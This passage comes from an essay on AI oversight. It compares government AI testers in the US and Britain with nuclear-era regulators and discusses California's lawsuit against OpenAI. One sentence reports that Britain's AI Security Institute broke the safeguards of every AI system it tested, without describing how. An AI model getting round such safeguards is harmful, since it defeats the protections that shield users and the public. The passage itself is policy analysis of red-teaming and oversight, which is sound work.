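The weakness of Thomas's plan is that perhaps a dozen members, all rich and influential, would each have a seat on the board that governed them. He proposes independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers. Much would then depend on whether the federal agency was willing to overrule the board. The Joint Committee's record with the AEC shows that a powerful overseer can come to share the aims of the organization it oversees.

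### Governments that promote and test AI

Moving the tests into government would not by itself separate safety from promotion. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American industry. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a department that also wants AI companies to invest in the country. Either government might prefer that its testers not embarrass an important company, as the Public Health Service's superiors preferred that it keep quiet about fallout.

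The British institute has published unwelcome results anyway, reporting that its researchers broke the safeguards of every AI system they tested. This is some evidence that a government with an interest in AI can report bad news about it. Publishing this result was a fairly easy test of independence, though, because it applied to every system tested and so singled out no company, and because the institute has no power to stop a release.

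California also has a financial interest in AI. The industry's growth helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and half of the venture capital behind that growth went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Attorney General Bonta still sued OpenAI. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, and his office is not responsible for the budget or for attracting investment. He may have had political reasons, but he did not have to choose between enforcing the law and protecting a program he ran.
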